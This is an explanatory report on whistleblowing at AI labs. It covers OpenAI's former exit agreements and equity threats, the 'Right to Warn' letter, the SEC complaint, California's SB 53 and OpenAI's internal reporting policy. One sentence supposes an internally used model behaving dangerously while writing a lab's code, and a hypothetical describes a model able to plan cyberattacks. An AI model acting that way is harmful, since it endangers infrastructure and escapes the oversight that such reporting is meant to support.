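# Whistleblowing at AI labs: from private concern to internal report, expert advice and outside disclosure

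## What whistleblowing at an AI lab is and the stages a concern can pass through

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger by someone who works, or used to work, for the organisation responsible. Most researchers use Janet Near and Marcia Miceli's 1985 definition, in which current or former members of an organisation reveal illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to people who may be able to act on them. This covers conduct that breaks no law and reports made only within the organisation, so a researcher who tells a board member that the company skipped a safety test is a whistleblower, as is one who tells a newspaper.

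Whistleblowing at AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), drew wide public attention in the spring of 2024. In May, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign away their right to criticise the company. On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that labs know a great deal about the risks of their own systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments about them, so employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. The controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork also helped persuade lawmakers that AI workers needed new protections, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025).

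### From private doubt to public disclosure

A concern normally starts as a private one. For example, an engineer might notice that a model's launch document describes a test result more favourably than the logs justify, but not yet know whether this is a mistake, a difference of judgement or something worse. Internal escalation means raising the concern with someone at the company who has the power to act on it. Consultation means asking a lawyer or an independent expert for advice while sharing as little confidential information as possible. Disclosure means giving information about the concern to an outside authority (a regulator, an attorney general or a legislature) or to the press and the public.

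Consultation is hard to classify. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible recipients of a report into the employer, government bodies and the public, which includes anyone outside the company and the relevant part of government. By that definition, an employee who shows an internal document to an outside researcher just to ask whether it is worrying has made a public disclosure, even if the researcher tells no one. (Lawyers are a different case, because US trade secret law lets whistleblowers confide in an attorney under certain conditions.) Whether a consultation counts as disclosure therefore depends largely on what the employee includes in the question. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, designed its advice service to address this problem by having employees submit questions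 anonymously and leave out sensitive details.

| Stage | Who learns of the concern | What information leaves the employee's hands | Can the employee undo the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private concern | Nobody else | None | Yes |
| Internal escalation | A manager, the legal or compliance team, or the board | The concern and any evidence attached to it, all of it still inside the lab | Partly. The employee can drop the complaint, but the recipient will remember it, and who made it unless it was anonymous |
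| Consultation | A lawyer or an independent expert | Ideally a general question; a lawyer may need the facts | Mostly, if the question held nothing confidential |
| Report to an authority | Officials, and possibly the lab once they start asking questions | Facts and often documents | No. Officials can go on without the employee |
| Public disclosure | Everyone, including the lab and its competitors | Whatever the employee or the journalist publishes | No |

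Employees don't have to take these steps in order. They may see a lawyer before talking to a manager, go straight to a regulator, or raise the concern with the company again after a consultation. The table's order is also debatable, since an anonymous question to an outside expert is easier to take back than a signed complaint to one's boss, which is one reason to consult an expert before escalating.

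Research on other workplaces suggests that people usually raise a concern more than once. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) traced 868 cases from a British charity's advice line for people with workplace concerns. Callers generally made two or even three attempts inside the organisation before they tried anyone outside, if they ever did, and they tended to look for a more independent recipient each time. The sample leaves out employees who never sought advice. The paper also cites older interviews with more than 200 American whistleblowers, which suggest that people often move through the stages without planning to. Many had become whistleblowers almost by accident, after telling a manager about a problem and expecting the manager to fix it. Attempts to discredit or punish them often turned them into determined opponents.

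*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, signed by thirteen people, accepts that employees should use an anonymous reporting route before going public, once their lab offers an adequate one to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Until then, it argues, employees should remain free to go to the public.

### How many people try inside first

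The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the securities markets and pays awards to people whose tips lead to successful enforcement. According to its *OWB 2021 Annual Report* (2022), about 60% of that year's award recipients were current or former insiders of the organisation they reported. More than 75% of those insiders had either raised the concern internally or understood that a supervisor or the compliance staff already knew. That group is somewhat over 45% of all recipients, and some of its members may not have told anyone at the company. Advocates for AI whistleblowers cite this figure, but its short form, that three quarters of award recipients first tried to raise the matter internally, is broader than the report supports.

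Award recipients are also a small and unusual group. In fiscal year 2025 the agency received about 27,000 tips, some 12,000 of them from two people, and made awards to 48 individuals, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In some years the numbers are tiny. In the SEC's *2019 Annual Report Whistleblower Program*, seven of eight recipients had reported to their company. The agency may raise an award if the whistleblower used internal channels, which gives people a reason to use them and to mention it afterwards. A lab employee worried about a dangerous model usually can't expect such a reward. The SEC has also stopped publishing the share of recipients who reported internally. The law professor Alexander Platt noted in *Going Dark(er)* (2023) that the agency had published this figure every year from fiscal 2014, then dropped it without explanation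 in fiscal 2022. Platt raises the possibility, without evidence either way, that the agency had found its own records unreliable.

The larger problem with applying the figure to AI labs is that it is based only on people who eventually reached an authority. It leaves out employees who told a manager and saw the problem fixed, and those who kept quiet. It also concerns securities violations, which are defined in law and have a regulator that takes reports of them.

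Even so, people probably do tend to report internally before they go outside. Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite surveys of Australian public servants in which 97% of whistleblowing began inside the organisation and 90% stayed there. In Transformer's late 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a reporter with long experience of whistleblowers says almost all of them had tried an official channel without success before they came to the press. The AI industry may have more exceptions. In an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one lab employee thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent and significant concerns, but preferred a more structured channel if one existed.

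### What only insiders can see

Employees matter as a source of information in any industry where companies know more than their regulators. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) reports that whistleblowers surface 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits surface 16.5%. The comparison with AI labs is imperfect because accountants know what fraud looks like, whereas people outside an AI lab may lack both the evidence and a settled idea of what to look for.

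Test results are the clearest example. A lab runs safety tests before it releases a model and largely decides what to publish about them. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers on how much they make public, gave major developers an average of 47% in 2024 for information about risks and 31% for information about how they reduce them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by academics and policy experts at the request of the state's governor, cites these scores. The scores are two years old, and California has since put some transparency duties on labs. But readers of a published summary still have little way to check it against the test logs.

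Security is even harder to see from outside. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, has the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists basic precautions, such as access controls and systems for detecting insider threats, that outsiders could not verify at the leading labs. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a description of the defences would help a thief. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a proposal for what labs should report about the models they run in-house, would therefore have labs submit most evidence on insider threats confidentially to regulators. Under that scheme, the public would still depend on officials or an employee to learn that the defences were poor.

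Labs also use some models only inside the company, either before release or instead of releasing them. Customers and journalists can't try these models, so if one behaves dangerously while writing the lab's code, for example, only people inside the company would see it happen.

External evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, narrow the gap somewhat by testing a lab's models or investigating its incidents. But the lab decides how long and how deep their access is, and what they can publish. Their legal position can also be weak. In July 2026 AIWI warned that the main federal bill on AI whistleblowers, as drafted, could leave evaluators on contract to a lab unprotected.

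Insiders also have blind spots. Wilson and colleagues point to Boeing, where ten more employees came forward publicly after the death of a whistleblower, Joshua Dean. Each had seen safety hazards, but none could give a full account because they did not know of one another. A lab employee may likewise see only part of a problem, or see a real problem without knowing that another team has already solved it.

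### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits badly

Most employees in the United States work at will, which means that either side can end the job at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower law forbids retaliation, which is harm an employer does to a worker for raising a concern, from isolation at the office to dismissal. If whistleblower law does not cover a report, the at-will rule applies and the lab can fire the person who made it.

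Many reports about AI would not be legally protected, because the statutes mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. The most important statute for lab employees is section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank. It covers reports of a violation of any law or regulation, made either to the government or inside the company, but not reports of a serious danger to the public that involves no violation. Forty-four states also have a "public policy" exception to at-will employment, but courts have wanted the whistleblower to name a specific statute that the employer broke, as Wilson and colleagues explain. Only a few states, including New York, protect reports of a serious danger even when no law is broken. Federal law has dedicated protections for workers in aviation, nuclear power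 and mining, but none for those in AI. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, fills part of the gap for some lab employees. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still a bill in July 2026.

Bullock and Arnold, writing a few months before SB 53 became law, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case. In a routine safety test, a lab finds that a new model, with a little coaxing, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the lab adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could get around, publicly misstates the test results and releases the model. A creative prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but before one it is very uncertain whether the lab has broken the law. An employee who had quietly told a government agency about the test could not count on any remedy if the lab fired them.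 At that time, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* pointed out, a lab could also ignore its own published safety policy and perhaps break no law, though this is the kind of thing an employee would notice. SB 53 now requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

Employees have tried to work around the gap. In July 2024 OpenAI staff complained to the SEC about the company's restrictive agreements. They also argued that if the company failed to meet its public safety commitments, it had misled investors and so committed securities fraud. Wilson and colleagues point out that this argument depends on the lab having made such commitments, so staff at a lab that made none would have nothing to report.

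Protecting only reports of lawbreaking has the advantage of a fairly clear test. A law that protected every worry about AI would protect people who simply disagree with a product decision, and Bullock and Arnold concede that it might also let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor. The federal bill addresses this by protecting reports of a "substantial and specific danger" if they go to the government or to someone inside the company. Bullock and Arnold accept that fears about highly speculative future harms would probably stay unprotected. Those fears include some of the gravest that people have about AI.

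Laws and company policies also differ on how well founded a belief must be. Good faith means that the employee honestly believes the concern is real. Reasonable cause to believe also requires that the facts known to the employee support the belief. An engineer who hears over lunch that someone has stolen a model's weights, and believes it, is in good faith, while one who has seen the access logs probably has reasonable cause. Wilson and colleagues describe reasonable cause as the usual test in states with specific laws. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, published in Tech Policy Press, criticizes SB 53 for requiring more than good faith.

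Contracts can also restrict what employees say. A non-disclosure agreement forbids an employee to share confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based entirely on public facts. OpenAI's exit paperwork contained very broad versions of both, and staff who refused to sign stood to lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Bullock and Arnold think there is some chance that a court would refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but a former employee would have to risk a lawsuit to find out.

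## What keeps a concern private: uncertainty, contracts and equity

An employee may keep a concern private for reasons other than a contract. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it tried to build AI that is generally smarter than people. He also refused to sign exit paperwork that would have barred him from criticising the company. But when users asked him about this in the online forum thread *simeon_c's Shortform*, he replied that he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say, and that the prospect of media attention scared him a little.

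### Doubt, loyalty and money

An employee first has to decide whether anything is wrong, which can be hard. Employees told The Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its model GPT-4o to meet a May 2024 launch date, and a company representative admitted to squeezing the tests into a week. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Both accounts could be true. No law set how long the tests should take, and a tester who thought a week was too short might not have known what other testers had found or why managers thought a week was enough.

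People who are sure that something is wrong may still keep quiet. A former OpenAI employee who later worked at the external evaluator METR explained why in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post about the company's exit agreements. The commenter had signed one of the agreements, but fear of a financial penalty had never affected their decisions. Confidentiality and the wish to be a neutral researcher rather than a campaigner mattered more. Almost any criticism based on something seen inside a lab would break a non-disclosure agreement. Labs also have informal ways of responding to a critic, such as losing interest in joint research or making life harder for the critic's colleagues, which may deter even someone willing to risk their own career. This is one person's account, and METR needs the labs' cooperation, so informal pressure probably matters more there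 than it would for an engineer leaving the industry.

Equity can also discourage employees from speaking out. OpenAI has paid its staff largely in equity. Because the company was private, they could sell their shares only when it organised a sale, known as a tender offer. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, had about $700,000 in shares that he couldn't sell until after a stock market listing and a further waiting period. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that they made up a huge proportion of his net worth. The shares had not stopped him from recently announcing on social media that the leading labs were overvalued, but that complaint was about the business. An employee who warns that a model is dangerous could lower the value of their own shares and those of every colleague, even if the company never threatens anyone.

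### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

Since at least 2017, OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign what *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* describes as a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The promise was part of a general release, in which the leaver gives up legal claims against the employer. Another clause required the leaver to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". OpenAI threatened anyone who broke these promises with liability for all the damages it might incur, with no stated limit.

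How much the agreement prohibited is debatable. The forum post's authors first read one clause as a ban on anything that might harm OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, argued that it only forbade stealing the company's business relationships, and the authors conceded that he might be right. The effect of the secrecy clause was clearer. Outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no complaints or had promised not to voice them.

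The first employees to leave OpenAI had no equity to lose, because it was then only a nonprofit. By 2019 the company had tied the release to vested equity. Vox broke the story on May 17, 2024, then obtained hundreds of pages of company documents and explained how the arrangement worked. Under the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled employees' equity, departing employees who did not sign a release within 60 days lost their vested units, as OpenAI called its shares. A letter in the exit paperwork repeated the condition.

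In practice, departing employees could have much less than 60 days to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days. When people asked for more time to consult a lawyer, company representatives pushed back, and most people gave in. The representatives warned one person that not signing could affect their equity.

After one former employee declined to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI changed its approach and told him that people who didn't sign would be shut out of future tender offers. He would still own his units but might never be able to sell them, and the company could truthfully say that it had not taken anyone's equity. The incorporation documents gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could take part in tender offers. They also allowed it to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, which gave current employees a reason to be careful too.

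The legal basis for this was doubtful. A contract normally requires each side to give something of value, and companies that want departing employees to sign an agreement usually offer extra severance pay. OpenAI instead offered leavers equity they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". The former employee who went to METR later took legal advice and came to understand that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. But someone with seven days to decide and perhaps millions of dollars at stake would have found it hard to rely on that.

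*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that more than 500 people may have signed non-disparagement agreements with the company. The estimate is based on an incomplete list of former staff, not a count of agreements. Some people on the list had moved to the US and British governments' AI safety institutes or to Apollo Research, all of which test AI models. The paper raises the concern that they could hardly judge OpenAI fairly if they had secretly promised not to criticise it. One commenter doubted that this mattered much, since officials and evaluators rarely criticise individual companies in public anyway.

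### What Kokotajlo refused and what OpenAI withdrew

Kokotajlo told OpenAI that he could not sign because he thought the policy unethical. By his account the company accepted this, and he expected to lose his vested equity 60 days later. He guessed that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity's value at nearly $2 million.

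Although his refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, he still owed it the confidentiality he had promised when he joined. He could tell the public that he no longer trusted the company, but he could not support this with, for example, an unpublished test result.

OpenAI backed down within a week of the first story. On May 18 its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that he had not known about the equity provision and that the company had never used it. Vox then found his signature on the incorporation documents, dated April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, whose signature was on a letter setting out the 60-day condition, told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier.

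According to NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI wrote to former employees on May 23 that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) noted that the release did not cover former staff whom the company had also promised not to disparage.

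In its messages, OpenAI told some recipients that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement and told others that it was releasing them from particular clauses. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI #8* that a statement of intent is very different from a release. The messages' legal effect was also in doubt because the original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. One former employee wanted to announce their release but noticed that they were still not supposed to admit that the agreement existed, so they wrote to the company for permission.

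OpenAI was also slower to deal with the threat about tender offers. Its spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change, but Vox pressed for a commitment. By August 2024 Altman was describing both the non-disparagement terms and the power to cancel vested equity as void. OpenAI also promised a group of senators that it would not enforce the non-disparagement agreements, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024).

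### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024 one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about the company's agreements. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed up on July 1 with a letter to the agency's chair. The Washington Post obtained the letter through a Senate office.

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17. eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* gives the current text, which prohibits "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as such an action, though the rule exempts some agreements that protect information related to a client's legal representation. The rule applies to privately held companies such as OpenAI as well as listed ones, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI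 Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024).

The whistleblowers' law firm set out four alleged violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
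- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, even where the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The demand for consent is probably the most serious of these for someone with a safety concern, because an employee who has to ask permission before going to a regulator must tell the employer about the report before making it. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. That may be accurate, but an employee who had read only the contract might not have known about this protection.

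Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, to make the company tell past and present staff about their rights, and to fine it for each improper agreement. He also argued that correcting the wording afterwards was no defence, because in its first case of this kind the SEC had sanctioned the contractor KBR even though KBR agreed to correct its wording.

Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. AIWI notes that nobody has publicly disclosed any direct action on the complaint. Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI on August 1, 2024, asking for its revised agreements, the number of employees who had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and details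 of any SEC investigations. His staff had requested records twice in July, and the company had not supplied them as of the week of the letter.

The SEC still enforces the rule, though less severely than it used to. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker $148,000 over separation agreements that 148 former staff had signed. The agreements let people talk to the SEC but made them give up any award for doing so, much as the OpenAI agreements allegedly did. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) calculates the fine at $1,000 a contract and calls it a significant decrease from many earlier penalties. At that rate, 500 agreements would cost a company $500,000, around a quarter of what Kokotajlo alone had at stake. A fine that small is unlikely to deter a large lab, although the bad publicity might.

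Rule 21F-17 also protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities law violations. It does not protect an employee who wants to tell a different regulator, or a newspaper, about a dangerous model.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

The open letter of June 4, 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sought promises from the labs to fill that gap. Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current employees and two of the former ones stayed anonymous. The other five former employees, Kokotajlo, Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, signed by name. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

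The signatories asked the labs for four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can voice concerns to any of these or to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
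4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Critics noted that the letter revealed little. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day, Casey Newton wrote that anyone hoping for startling allegations would probably be disappointed. In the accompanying New York Times article, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Newton also gave the obvious explanation, that confidentiality agreements stopped the signatories from saying more.

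That reply is reasonable but incomplete. OpenAI had just released most former staff from their non-disparagement promises, but the confidentiality terms they had accepted on joining still applied, and those terms prevent someone from describing an internal test. They don't prevent anyone from explaining what safe development would look like in practice, which Newton also found missing. But the letter was mainly a request for a procedure. Nanda said he had nothing in particular to warn about at Google DeepMind or at Anthropic, where he had worked before. He signed because he thought any lab trying to build such consequential technology should have the protections.

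Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, raised a more substantial objection. He thought the commitment on confidential information would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged fit, and that some disclosures from a leading lab could themselves be dangerous. He also feared it would damage trust between lab leaders and staff. By his account, employees had long been free to worry about AI in public, even about human extinction, as long as they kept the company's secrets. He thought it would have been enough to ask for freedom to discuss risks without revealing confidential material. thezvi also had doubts about the commitment, but pointed out that under Achiam's alternative an employee would have nowhere to turn if there were a grave danger and the official process had failed or didn't exist. Achiam overstates the demand when he calls it carte blanche, because the letter requires people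 to try any adequate process first, though it leaves open who decides that the process has failed.

### Which demands the labs have met

OpenAI has largely met the demand about criticism and equity, except for mutual agreements. It did most of this in response to press coverage, about two weeks before the letter appeared.

Labs have made partial progress on anonymous reporting. OpenAI set up a hotline for employees to raise concerns anonymously, and in October 2024 it became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic later published one too, and OpenAI then updated its own, according to The Information. In late 2025 neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about whether they would publish one. The letter had asked for more than an internal channel, though, and labs seem to have done least about the independent organisation.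 AIWI offers employees outside advice, but on its own initiative. When it campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, an AI company it has not named sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether a company has a culture of open criticism. Sayidali and colleagues point to a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Outsiders can't tell which side is right, and colleagues who can't tell either may decide that speaking up is too risky.

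No major lab appears to have accepted the demand about sharing confidential information with the public. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic supported California's SB 53.

### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

OpenAI backed down when its contracts became public, but Meta did not back down in its dispute with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook who published a critical memoir, *Careless People*. According to Transformer, Meta's staff denounced the book on social media, and the company then enforced an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting it.

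An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. It restricts speech only when combined with another promise, such as one not to disparage the company. The hearing is usually private, which is an advantage for the employer.

Readers could still buy *Careless People*, but its author, Wynn-Williams, could not discuss it with them. The restriction was still in force months later, when she appeared at a public event in London with the writer Cory Doctorow. Whenever the conversation came near Facebook, she mimed sealing her lips and gestured to him to answer. A lab employee may likewise still be bound by a contract after publishing a concern. Journalists and legislators usually have questions after a disclosure, and the person best able to answer them may have to stay silent. Her case concerned a memoir about a social media company, so it is only a rough guide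 to how an arbitrator would treat a warning about a dangerous AI model.

### What a contract can and cannot forbid in 2026

In the United States, whether a lab can enforce an ordinary duty of confidentiality depends mostly on who receives the information. Labs have good reasons to want such a duty and can normally enforce it, but the law prevents them from enforcing it against disclosures to some recipients.

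| What the employee wants to do | Can a contract forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Report a possible securities violation to the SEC | No. Rule 21F-17 also covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement |
| Accept an SEC award for the report | No. The SEC fined Foot Locker over agreements that waived awards |
| Tell a lawyer a trade secret in confidence, in order to report suspected lawbreaking | No. Federal trade secret law gives the employee immunity |
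| Make a report that SB 53 protects, as one of the safety staff the law covers | No. SB 53 bans contracts that prevent it |
| Tell an authority about a danger that breaks no law, without SB 53's protection | Possibly. It depends on the state and on the contract |
| Criticise the company using only public facts | Often, if the employee signed a non-disparagement agreement in return for something of value. A court might still refuse to enforce it against a genuine whistleblower |
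| Give confidential documents to a journalist or an outside researcher | Generally yes |

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees of AI companies, as well as independent contractors. Its sponsor, Senator Grassley, tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

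## Reporting a concern inside the company

Labs restrict what employees can tell outsiders, but they generally want employees to report problems internally. Since January 2026, California has required the largest labs to give safety staff an anonymous way to report certain dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies on how they handle internal reports, although Anthropic's covers only breaches of one safety policy. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published less.

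Suppose an engineer tells a manager that a model's launch document overstates a safety test result, and the manager isn't interested. What happens next depends on the lab, how the engineer words the report and, in California, the engineer's job.

### What California law requires

SB 53 added section 1107.1 to the California Labor Code (full text on FindLaw). Subsection (e) requires large developers to provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports from covered employees. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use the process if they believe in good faith that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. Every month, the developer must update the person who made the report on the investigation and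 any action taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

The quarterly duty is probably more valuable than the monthly one, because it makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a report and for directors to claim later that they never knew. To update an anonymous employee under the monthly duty, a lab needs a system that lets both sides exchange messages without revealing who the employee is.

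The law leaves many of the details to the labs. It doesn't define a reasonable process, set a deadline for finishing an investigation, or require an investigator who is independent of management. It also gives the employee no right of appeal.

The law also makes it easier to use the channel than to qualify for protection afterwards. An employee acting in good faith can send an anonymous report. But if the lab identifies and punishes them, section 1107.1 protects them only if they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported. The report must also have gone to someone with authority over them, to another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem, or to certain authorities. A compliance officer may not be a covered employee, so it is unclear whether every report through a lab's official channel would qualify.

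### How OpenAI handles a report

OpenAI's thirteen-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, replaced a three-page document from 2024. The January version was still on OpenAI's website in July. The policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, and it divides their reports into two categories.

Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a workplace health and safety risk. An AI safety concern is a good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include weak safeguards, gaps in red-teaming (testers' attempts to make a model misbehave) and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published plan for managing severe risks from its models.

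An OpenAI employee can report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, human resources, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports. OpenAI (2026) dates the hotline to April 2024, the month before the public row over its exit agreements. For safety concerns, the company prefers ordinary discussion among colleagues because, it says, judging them takes a lot of context. But employees can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time if they feel uncomfortable with that or think the issue needs more attention.

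OpenAI's compliance team runs the reporting line and can reply to anonymous users. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify them. This protects an engineer less if only four people had access to the test logs described in the report.

If OpenAI treats the report as misconduct, it follows these steps:

1. It aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns the report to a team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. It may also notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious.
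3. An investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or company policy.
4. The investigator discusses the findings with people who need to know, such as HR, and then agrees the outcome and any discipline with the appropriate manager.
5. OpenAI tells the employee when it has resolved the issue. Absent extenuating circumstances, it gives an update within 30 days of the report.
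6. In some cases, including retaliation and harassment, it may check on the employee 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

OpenAI handles safety concerns through a different process, which it says is "not considered a formal investigation". Compliance and relevant experts check whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. If so, they can take no further action. Otherwise, they can take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on safety decisions) or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI warns that not everyone will be completely satisfied with the result.

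The two-day and 30-day deadlines appear only in the procedure for misconduct. Someone who raises a safety concern can expect Compliance to follow up and to tell them when the review ends, but OpenAI gives no deadline for either.

There is a reasonable argument for treating the two kinds of report differently. Whether a week was long enough to test GPT-4o, for example, is a question of judgement, and an investigator looking for a broken rule might have little to contribute. But a review could find that senior people knew about a danger and accepted it, and treat this as a satisfactory answer. An employee who thinks those people are wrong would get no independent opinion on the danger.

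The boundary between the categories is also unclear, and the policy has no rule for sorting borderline cases. An intentional breach of OpenAI's safety policies is misconduct, while noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework is listed as a safety concern. If the engineer writes that a colleague deliberately misdescribed the test, the report alleges misconduct and should lead to an investigation. If the engineer writes only that the launch document is wrong, the report may lead to a review instead. But the engineer probably doesn't know why the document is wrong, and finding out would normally be the investigator's job. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and OpenAI counts lawbreaking as misconduct, so an employee who suspects a breach of the framework has good reason to mention the law in the report.

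| | SB 53, section 1107.1(e) | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports | Required | Yes, through the Integrity Line | Yes, through the Integrity Line |
| Question to settle | Left to the lab | Did anyone break the law or company policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| Updates to the employee | Monthly, on the investigation and any action | An update within 30 days, and notice when resolved | Notice when the review ends |
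| Who hears at the top | Officers and directors, every quarter, except those accused | The board's Audit Committee, in some serious cases | Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee, where appropriate |
| Right of appeal | None | None | None |

OpenAI has clearly fixed one problem alleged in the 2024 SEC complaint, that staff needed its consent before making a report. It now tells staff they can report to an outside authority without notifying the company first, and it points them to the California Attorney General's hotline.

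### How good is OpenAI's policy?

AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations, five of which it called critical. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI's preliminary assessment, found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of the 13, including three of the critical ones: a central role for Compliance in place of Legal, a separate category for AI safety concerns, and deadlines for replying to employees. OpenAI told AIWI that it had started the revision before receiving the recommendations.

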